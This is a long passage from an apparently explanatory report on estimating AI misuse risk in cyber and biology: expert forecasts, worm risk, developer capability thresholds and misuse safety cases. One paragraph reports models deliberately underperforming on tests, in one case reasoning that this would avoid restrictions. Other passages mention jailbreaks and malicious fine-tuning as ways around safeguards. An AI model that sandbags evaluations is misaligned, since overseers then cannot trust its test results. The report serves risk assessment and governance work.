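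This kind of increase has a ceiling. Even if AI made success certain at all five stages, the chance of technical success would rise to 59%, about nine times the baseline. The number of attackers, the attempts they make and the damage they do have no such limit, and experts find it hardest to agree on those factors.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each benchmark task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates in each round.

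Some of the disagreement was about whether technical help matters at all. One argument in the workshop was that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang is being accepted by it. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work without a gang, using old ransomware code that is freely available. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that was good at hacking puzzles would be any better at persuading a victim to pay. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, and many experts found it hard to base an estimate for that stage on a benchmark task.

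Some experts also seemed to struggle with the questions. One estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

Because the exercise took so much expert time, Murray and colleagues ran it for only this scenario. For all nine scenarios, they also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

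For the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the total would be 37 times lower if all three were 70% lower. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

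The results for eight of the nine scenarios come from a source that gave much lower answers than people did in the only direct comparison. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

### What the nine models show

In the last step, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's answers into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation. They compare means, which avoids the problem with Righetti's medians.

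The estimated damage with the AI of October 2025 is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase is largest for the amateur's invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped with researching victims and writing convincing emails. If AI could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks, the estimates would be significantly higher still. No single factor accounts for the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the main factor.

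The estimated damage falls in only two scenarios, espionage against a weapons maker and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found another cause. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline had. Narrowing a lopsided distribution in this way lowers its mean, so AI can appear to reduce damage even if nobody expects it to help the defenders. The same narrowing affected individual factors in some other scenarios, so a few of the reported increases may be too small.

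Other errors raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use the AI model's full abilities, with no effective safeguards, and they leave out any improvement in defences. They made these choices because attackers could still get round safeguards on the best models, and because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But readers will be misled if they take the result as a neutral best estimate of what a commercial model with safeguards would do.

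Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact figures yet, though they hope regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm. They think the models are already useful for comparing risks and finding the assumptions that matter most.

### What independence does to the upper end

Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some runs in which everything is bad at once. But given the benchmark score, the simulation draws each of that expert's factors separately, which treats the expert's possible errors as independent.

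The factors may well not be independent. Suppose an expert has overestimated the defences of small firms. Every technical stage is then easier than the expert thought, and the damage is probably greater too. Asking for the chance of each stage given success at the previous one doesn't solve this, because the expert could make the same mistake about all of them. If the computer draws a value for each factor separately, it will usually combine a high value for one with a low value for another, and they will partly cancel out.

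For example, suppose four lognormal factors each have a 90% interval from a third of their median to three times their median. The median of their product is the same however closely the factors are linked, but its mean and the upper end of its 90% interval depend on how closely they are linked.

| Correlation between the factors (on a logarithmic scale) | 95th percentile of the product | Mean of the product |
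|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 times the median | 2.4 times the median |
| 0.5 | 32 times the median | 9 times the median |
| 1 (they rise and fall together) | 81 times the median | 35 times the median |

With a moderate correlation of 0.5, the expected harm is almost four times as high as it would be with independent factors.

Links between factors can also lower the estimate. The workshop experts pointed out that groups that attack more often are more likely to attract attention, and that if AI draws in new attackers, they may be less skilled than existing ones. In both cases a high value for one factor goes with a low value for another, so assuming independence would overstate the upper end of the estimate. Best estimates need some judgement about these links, and Righetti made one for one of his estimates. Assuming that there are no links is also a judgement, and is probably wrong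 for shared uncertainties such as the quality of defences.

### Uncertainty about an average

The spread in SaferAI's results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, but doesn't measure how much the damage would vary from year to year. An analyst who knew the exact chance and cost of the earlier trillion-dollar event would report its expected harm with no uncertainty, although the actual loss in any year would be either zero or a trillion dollars.

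The difference affects what a developer or regulator can claim. In the abstract of the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". The distribution in the cyber paper supports a different kind of statement, which they also give as an example: one can be 90% confident that *expected* annual damage will exceed some amount.

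An average should include rare disasters, but an expert who estimates it directly has to weigh them in their head. If 999 of every 1,000 attacks cost $200,000 each, and one spreads to the victim's customers and costs $1 billion, the average is $1.2 million. An expert who thinks mainly of ordinary attacks might say $200,000, a sixth of the true average, and be quite confident about it. The simulation can't correct this error, because its damage distribution has a fixed upper limit, fitted to the range the expert gave.

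In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think rare catastrophes probably do contribute much of the expected harm per attack, and that modelling them separately would probably be more accurate than relying on experts to allow for them. They add that decision-makers may prefer to see the probability of exceeding a given loss rather than an average.

How much this matters depends on the scenario. Ransomware can do limited damage to a firm with $10 million to $50 million in revenue, and the yearly total comes from many such attacks. In the larger power-grid scenario, most of the risk comes from a single, rare attack that cuts off about a million customers and costs billions of dollars.

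### Self-spreading attacks

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers a worm, malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The two best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both date from 2017. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that both could have been far worse. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

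Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI concerns worms that destroy or lock data. It focuses on one bottleneck, the ability to develop "elite exploits", their term for ways of taking control of widely used software without any action by the user. Their main evidence is that attackers quickly did the rest of the work once such exploits became public. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Individual hackers also regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, which suggests that many people would be willing to do so if they could.

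Halstead and Righetti then ask what would happen if AI removed the bottleneck. In their scenario, a study finds that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. Anyone can download and run the AI models, which have no safeguards. They compare this scenario with a baseline in which AI stops improving.

They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. Respondents first read an earlier version of the report. They then estimated the three parts of a risk model: the attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage they would do. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, because an error in the model's structure would affect every estimate it produced. Researchers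 disagree about whether experts are better at estimating the overall risk or its parts.

In the direct estimates, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled in the AI scenario. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counted only the first major attack of the year, so the two results may not conflict.

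These figures are hard to check against the past. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, about $10 billion of it from NotPetya. Spread over 2017 to 2025, the total averages a little over $1 billion a year, and adding a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would nearly double that average. The historical record helps with worms, but most of its evidence comes from 2017, and someone who had made the same calculation in 2016 would have missed both attacks.

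A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even the worst-case versions of the 2017 attacks would not meet OpenAI's definition.

The respondents broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk, but disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already were. The median respondent thought safeguards on a company's own servers would reduce the risk, as would giving trusted defenders the AI model four months before everyone else. Respondents differed widely over how much these measures would help. Some doubted four months was long enough, and others thought skilled attackers would get round the safeguards.

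The survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti write that AI models at the time were good at finding software flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits, and that their ability to write exploits improved dramatically in 2026. The median expert had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look late. They do not think their condition has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards had been released to the public when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

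The survey's baseline assumed that AI would stop improving in 2025, so it is out of date. The estimates for the AI scenario are still usable because they depend on what attackers can do, not on when they become able to do it. For a developer with a model like Mythos, the relevant figure lies between the baseline and AI-scenario estimates, depending largely on who can access the model and how well its safeguards work.

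## The case for assuming the worst where evidence runs out

Forecasts that go out of date within months, as the worm study's did, are little help to a developer that has finished a model and must choose its safeguards now. Some people argue that the developer should skip the estimate and act as though the model has any dangerous ability that testing can't rule out, because a missed danger could do far more harm than an unneeded safeguard.

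A simple comparison shows when that argument works. On average, safeguards are worth having if

*chance that the model has the ability × harm the safeguards would then prevent > cost of the safeguards*

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth the money if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. Few tests could show that the chance is lower than that, so the developer loses little by installing the safeguards without estimating it. But if the only safeguard is to withhold the model, at a cost of $5 billion, the chance has to exceed 50%, and the developer needs an estimate.

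A supporter of best estimates can accept all of this, since the argument multiplies a probability by a harm like any other risk model. The two sides disagree over whether developers should estimate and publish that probability, or adopt the safeguards without an estimate because they can't rule out the harm.

One reason to apply safeguards before there is proof that a model needs them is that the evidence tends to come late. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that judging a model takes longer as it approaches a capability threshold. A developer that insisted on proof would have to delay the release or release the model without knowing whether it needed the safeguards.

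Low test scores can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the outside tester Apollo Research found that this coding model sometimes did so when asked about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases it reasoned that this would help it avoid restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to.

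### How developers test for the worst case

Attackers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Developers therefore prefer to test "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse. If a model still refuses a question during a test, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Counting refusals as successes can add a large margin to an estimate of a model's ability. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deliberately limited its answer on 30% of the questions, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 8.3%. If each model got 60% of the other questions right, counting those responses as successes would give GPT-5.2 Thinking a score of 72% and GPT-5.3-Codex 63%, though they might be equally able. The margin depends on how often a model refuses, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

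Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee the highest score. On a long virology task, Anthropic found that the finished versions of its models, which had refusal training, did better than the helpful-only versions.

Developers also allow models repeated attempts. In OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass 81% of the time. This is a fair test of an attacker who can retry without consequence, but it overstates the chances of one who sets off an alarm at the first attempt or loses months to a failed experiment.

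Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. To find the worst case, a developer can retrain a copy of the model to be good at dangerous tasks and then test it. If the retrained copy still can't do them, attackers with similar skill and money will probably fail too, although better-funded ones might not. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list this "malicious fine-tuning" among the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors. They point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

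A developer can also set its warning threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score clears the model and a high score only means that the company has to investigate further. Its "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a dangerous ability is present, are harder to run because they usually need human participants. OpenAI calls its early-warning levels "canary thresholds".

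Testers tend to assume that an attacker is patient and good at using AI. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, it allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it whenever it gave up.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires the higher protections if a model reaches this threshold, and also if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

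Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Soon after releasing its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to strengthen the protections for the next one, whether or not it had established a need by then. It wanted to be ready before the protections were necessary and to start improving them through use. The protections included filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

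The biology results were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan to acquire a bioweapon, relative to people with only the internet | Up to 2.8 times as good is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% suggests a dangerous ability | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
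| Questions about bioweapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that would work and also escape screening | Success for at least one pathogen | None |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, which specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded. People with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. The ratio of about 2.5 was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

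That was reasonable with so few participants. A rough calculation gives a 30% chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 if the 13 points describe the spread between people, and a 40% chance if they describe the uncertainty in the average.

The upper mark made less sense because no result could have reached it. The comparison group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have been only four times as good. Anthropic's alternative mark was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could clear the model or leave its status in doubt, but it could not have shown a significant added risk by Anthropic's own definition.

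Anthropic made several cautious assumptions. It removed the model's safeguards for the trial and compared the model with the tools of 2023. It also set a limit for written plans similar to the one it would set for real-world success, although it considers planning a much weaker test and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

The conclusion still took judgement. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both in the uncertain zone. But Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for that model, citing its weaker results elsewhere, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial.

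Anthropic says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results, but it gave no probability when it explained the decision on Claude Opus 4.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" in biology. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

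The results showed a modest advance. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a helpful-only version and found it about as good as the earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required searching many sources. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the newer model could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

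OpenAI argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that a series of small gains could carry a model across it, even if no single gain looked important. Testing can miss this if a developer compares each model only with the last one and clears it whenever the difference is small. Such a developer could clear ten models in a row without noticing that the tenth is dangerous.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution and gave no probability. Fortune (2025) quoted one defender of the decision, who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the accompanying safeguards. But once a developer has accepted this argument for one model, it will usually apply to the next, which is likely to be at least as capable. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating with almost the same explanation, and was still treating its models as High in biology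 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

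Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not far behind. The two models did equally well on challenges from hacking competitions. On a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The gap was larger on the cyber range, where the newer model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one passed 8.

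Irregular also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them. In a best estimate, that result would count heavily against the model having the dangerous ability. It did not affect the High rating, because OpenAI had already chosen which tests could rule out the ability, and the model had passed them all. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the rating as a conservative posture that canary thresholds can trigger. OpenAI again gave no probability that the model had the ability.

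Requiring a model to pass every test before it counts as dangerous can also let a dangerous model through. Suppose such a model has a 10% chance of failing each of three tests, through bad luck or poor prompting. If those chances are independent, it will fail at least one test 27% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the developer would have to set each pass mark low enough that a dangerous model would fail each test less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's advisers also look at other evidence, which should catch some of these cases.

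### Astra and the later Claude models

OpenAI's next level in cyber, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

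The further tests came much closer to measuring the feared ability than a quiz does. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

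On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which confirmed the cautious assumption after 25 days. Two days later, the company released the model with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities, having judged its safeguards good enough. Developers defend this kind of claim in safety cases.

Astra supports the case for acting early, but it is only one example, and OpenAI was judging its own model. In August the company gave no probability, and "cannot rule out" would have been correct whatever the tests had shown. If it had put the chance at 30% or 80%, outsiders could now start to check how well its warnings match what it later finds.

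A model's danger is harder to test directly in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but no one will have novices build and release a virus as a test. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if it found that the model did not need them. By July 2026, Anthropic was giving ASL-3 protections to a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, which it treated as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning those that relate to making known chemical or biological weapons.

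Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not have "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel weapons. It also judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, and on that basis kept the protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. It summarized both findings without giving a probability.

A comparison of this kind is only as reliable as the assessment of the earlier model. Anthropic itself had warned of a "frog-boiling effect" when it tested Claude Opus 4, in which gradual changes can hide when a threshold has been crossed. It therefore refused to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence that the model was safe.

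### How cautious inputs compound

The main objection to worst-case assumptions is that they compound. If six independent factors are lognormally distributed and the 95th percentile of each is three times its median, an analyst who multiplies the six 95th percentiles gets 3⁶, or 729, times the median of the product.

The product's true 95th percentile is only about 15 times its median, because six independent factors are very unlikely to all be near their 95th percentiles at once. On a logarithmic scale, the product's spread is √6, or about 2.45, times that of one factor. Each factor's 95th percentile is 3 times its median, so the product's is 3 to the power of 2.45 times its median. The cautious figure, which multiplies the six 95th percentiles together, is near the product's 99.997th percentile.

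| Number of factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is above the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the median | 3 times the median | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 9 times | 4.7 times | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 27 times | 6.7 times | 1 in 450 |
| 6 | 729 times | 15 times | 1 in 36,000 |

If the median harm is $10 million a year, then in the six-factor case the expected harm is about $38 million, the true 95th percentile is about $150 million, and the cautious figure is $7.3 billion.

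The cautious figure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the problem. If the analyst merges the six factors into three pairs, each pair has a 95th percentile 4.7 times its median. Multiplying those three percentiles gives 106 times the median instead of 729, although the risk and the uncertainty about it are the same.

The objection is weaker when the factors are correlated, as they may well be in the ransomware model. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of factors, the true 95th percentile is about 150 times the median, and the chance of exceeding the cautious figure of 729 times the median is 1 in 64. If the factors were perfectly correlated, the cautious figure would be the true 95th percentile.

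The developers also compound cautious assumptions in their ratings, but this is harder to see. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assumed that safeguards would fail, judged written plans against a limit meant for real-world success, and did not clear the model even though its result fell just inside that limit. Nobody multiplied these assumptions together, and the outcome was a choice between two levels of protection, not a dollar figure that could look absurd. The only sign of too much caution would be safeguards on models that don't need them.

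### Using a bound as a screen

Defenders of worst-case assumptions can reply that an upper bound and an estimate have different purposes. Suppose a regulator would tolerate $10 billion of harm a year. If the total is $7.3 billion with all six inputs at their most pessimistic values, the analyst doesn't need to settle the arguments over those inputs.

If the limit is $1 billion, the same calculation gives a result above it, but this is weak evidence of danger because the true 95th percentile is only $150 million. The analyst then has to replace the crudest assumptions with better evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra. An analyst who treated a failed screen as a finding of danger would skip that step.

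A screening test also stops being useful once every new model scores above its threshold. For a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic set the threshold at the average expert score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, so the test could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4.

An analyst who wants a cautious number can avoid most of the compounding by applying caution once, to the overall result, for example by running a Monte Carlo simulation and reporting the 95th percentile. In the six-factor example, setting every factor at its 75th percentile gives almost the same answer, about 15 times the median.

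One test can sometimes cover several steps. OpenAI's cyber range runs an attack from start to finish in a simulated network, so one success rate replaces separate guesses about each stage. History can also bound the overall chance of an attack, regardless of how many people tried or how often they failed. If the yearly chance of some kind of attack were above 6%, there would be less than a 5% chance of going 50 years without one. But 6% is 40 times Righetti's baseline for an engineered epidemic, and a record from before capable AI models existed can't bound how much those models might add to the risk.

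## Safety cases that argue misuse risk is low

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability may add safeguards, but must still decide whether the model is safe enough to release with them. In nuclear power, aviation and the railways, engineers support such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This puts the burden of proof on the developer.

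Missing evidence has a different effect in a safety case than in a best estimate or a worst-case analysis. Suppose nobody has tested whether a model can help with one stage of an attack. An analyst making a best estimate will guess, perhaps putting the chance at 20% with a wide interval. A developer that assumes the worst will act as if the model can help. In a safety case, the claim that the model can't help is unsupported, and so is any conclusion that depends on it. The developer has to run the test, find an argument that doesn't need the claim, or claim less, for instance that the model is safe for a small group of vetted customers.

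Without an outside reviewer, the company that wants to release the model will judge how much support its safety case needs.

### From a broad claim to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result or an expert's opinion to support it. Arguments connect each level to the next.

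Some arguments split a claim into parts. For example, a developer might conclude that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it poses none through any of five kinds of attack. Others replace a claim with one that is easier to check. If a model fails a set of test problems, a developer might infer that it is bad at finding flaws in real software.

Each step depends on a side-claim. Splitting the risk into a list of attacks works only if the list is complete and the small risks don't add up to a large one. Replacing real tasks with test problems works only if the problems and test conditions resemble the real ones. Goemans and colleagues write these side-claims down, along with "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. A critic can then challenge one step without disputing the whole argument.

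### The argument from inability

The simplest safety case argues that a model could not do serious harm even with no safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one based on capability red lines that the model must not cross, but doesn't claim it would be enough for a real system. Goemans and colleagues develop this argument for cyber misuse.

These safety cases treat known and novel types of attack separately. For the known types, the developer looks for the easiest harmful scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who is one tier above a non-expert.

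Testers can't try this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as hacking competition puzzles. They might run the model alone, with a human overseer, or as an assistant to human participants. If the model doesn't bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level in any of these set-ups, the developer concludes that the scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

That conclusion holds only if the developer's testing is cautious in several ways. The proxy tasks must be no harder than the real attack, since a model that fails a difficult puzzle may still be useful against a poorly defended target. Testers must draw out at least as much capability from the model as attackers would, including attackers who have months to work and tools that appear after the release. The "easiest" scenarios must be the easiest for an AI model, which may not be the ones that people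 find easiest. The AI agent in SaferAI's study, for instance, missed most of the easiest software flaws but found some much harder ones.

The pass mark also needs a margin below the apprentice's level, because otherwise a model that brought non-experts most of the way to that level would pass. If 10,000 non-experts each had a 0.01% chance of a successful attack, and the model raised it to 0.05%, the expected number of successes would rise from one to five, even though each person would still be less capable than an apprentice.

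A model's failure on proxy tasks is less reassuring if a dangerous model would often fail them too. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and a harmless model would fail the tasks 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 5%. If the tests are so poor that a dangerous model would fail half the time, the chance falls only to 19%.

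Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues would have them watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and show in advance that they can respond effectively. This relies on being able to withdraw the model, which developers can't do once they have published the weights.

Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because they think linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve. SaferAI does publish numbers, so that critics have something definite to dispute. Without a number, two people can accept every test result in the safety case and still disagree about whether the risk is "unacceptable".

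In 2024, developers of the most advanced models could still argue that their models were not capable enough to enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI can't make this argument for Astra in cybersecurity because it concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

### Safeguards as a cost in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that misuse risk is low. The main claim is that the model, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The example covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

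These safety cases treat safeguards as a way to slow attackers down. The developer pays a group of testers to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. The developer then combines the delay with an estimate of how long attackers will persist. Someone who would have succeeded after three months with an unprotected model might give up if the same work took nine months.

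The expected harm in a year is

*R = a × D × average of p(T)*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage per success, *T* is the time an attacker puts in, and *p(T)* is the chance of success after that much time. The average is over all attackers, patient and impatient. The developer calculates *R* once for a world with the protected model and once for a world without the model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

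The safeguards change only *p*. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days, and the safeguards add *E(r)* days. Then

*p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)*

which means that the novice reaches the same chance of success but takes longer to get there.

Clymer and colleagues describe the inputs without giving values, and refer readers to an interactive website for the settings behind their plot. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. They reuse the 20 attempts a year and $5 billion per success from the first section's example, and assume that the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs.

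| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success with no model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Expected harm per year | | $0.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

Someone who spends three months working against the safeguards makes as much progress as someone who spends one month with an unprotected model, so the safeguards lower the chance of success from 6% to 1%. The 8% in the last column is the chance after four months with the unprotected model.

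The model adds $3.6 billion of expected harm a year without safeguards and $0.3 billion with them, the latter all from the most patient tenth of attackers. The result depends heavily on how long the safeguards delay attackers. If the safeguards only doubled the time attackers need, and an unprotected model gave them a 2% chance of success after six weeks and 12% after six months, the model with safeguards would add $1 billion a year.

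### Cautious inputs and central guesses

The delay has the most direct evidence of any input, and Clymer and colleagues build caution into how the developer measures it. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. They can start with whichever requests they find easiest, while a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order. They are paid more if they succeed and own no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to hold back.

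Most of the other inputs come from expert judgement.

| Input | Main source | Cautious or central? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from safeguards | Paid testers | Cautious by design |
| Success with an unprotected model | Capability tests and expert judgement | Central, unless experts deliberately go high |
| Success with no model | Expert judgement | Central, unless experts deliberately go low |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement | Defined as an average |
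| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Defined as an average |
| Time attackers will put in | Expert judgement | Central, unless experts assume unusual patience |
| Requests per day | Expert judgement and capability tests | Meant to be a cautious upper bound |

Clymer and colleagues ask the experts to estimate these inputs conservatively, but it is not always obvious which direction is conservative. The model's contribution is the difference between harm with and without it, so a higher estimate of success without the model makes the model look safer. In the invented example, an analyst who doubled that estimate from 0.8% to 1.6% to be cautious would find that releasing the protected model reduced harm by $0.5 billion a year.

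The number of requests per day has a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound, but in their equation a higher number means that the safeguards add more delay to each day's progress, which lowers the estimated risk if nothing else changes.

They also list six simplifying assumptions. They accept that some are false but say that all can be made conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed. In the first section's example, an AI model raised the number of attempts from 20 to 24 and the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, which added $0.8 billion of harm a year. If the analyst enters 20 attempts, the formula gives only $0.5 billion. Entering 24 gives $0.6 billion, which is still too low because the formula then assumes that the four extra attempts would also have happened without the model. The analyst would have to enter 32 attempts to get the right answer.

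Another assumption is that the model affects risk only by saving attackers time. This is false in one case in Righetti's work on bioterrorism, where AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. A developer could account for this by raising its estimate of the damage per successful attack, but again only if it knows how much to raise it.

The outline of the safety case lists "expert assessment" as the evidence that the assumptions and inputs are conservative. The developer has the burden of proof, but can meet it for these steps by finding experts who agree. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

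### When safeguards stop working

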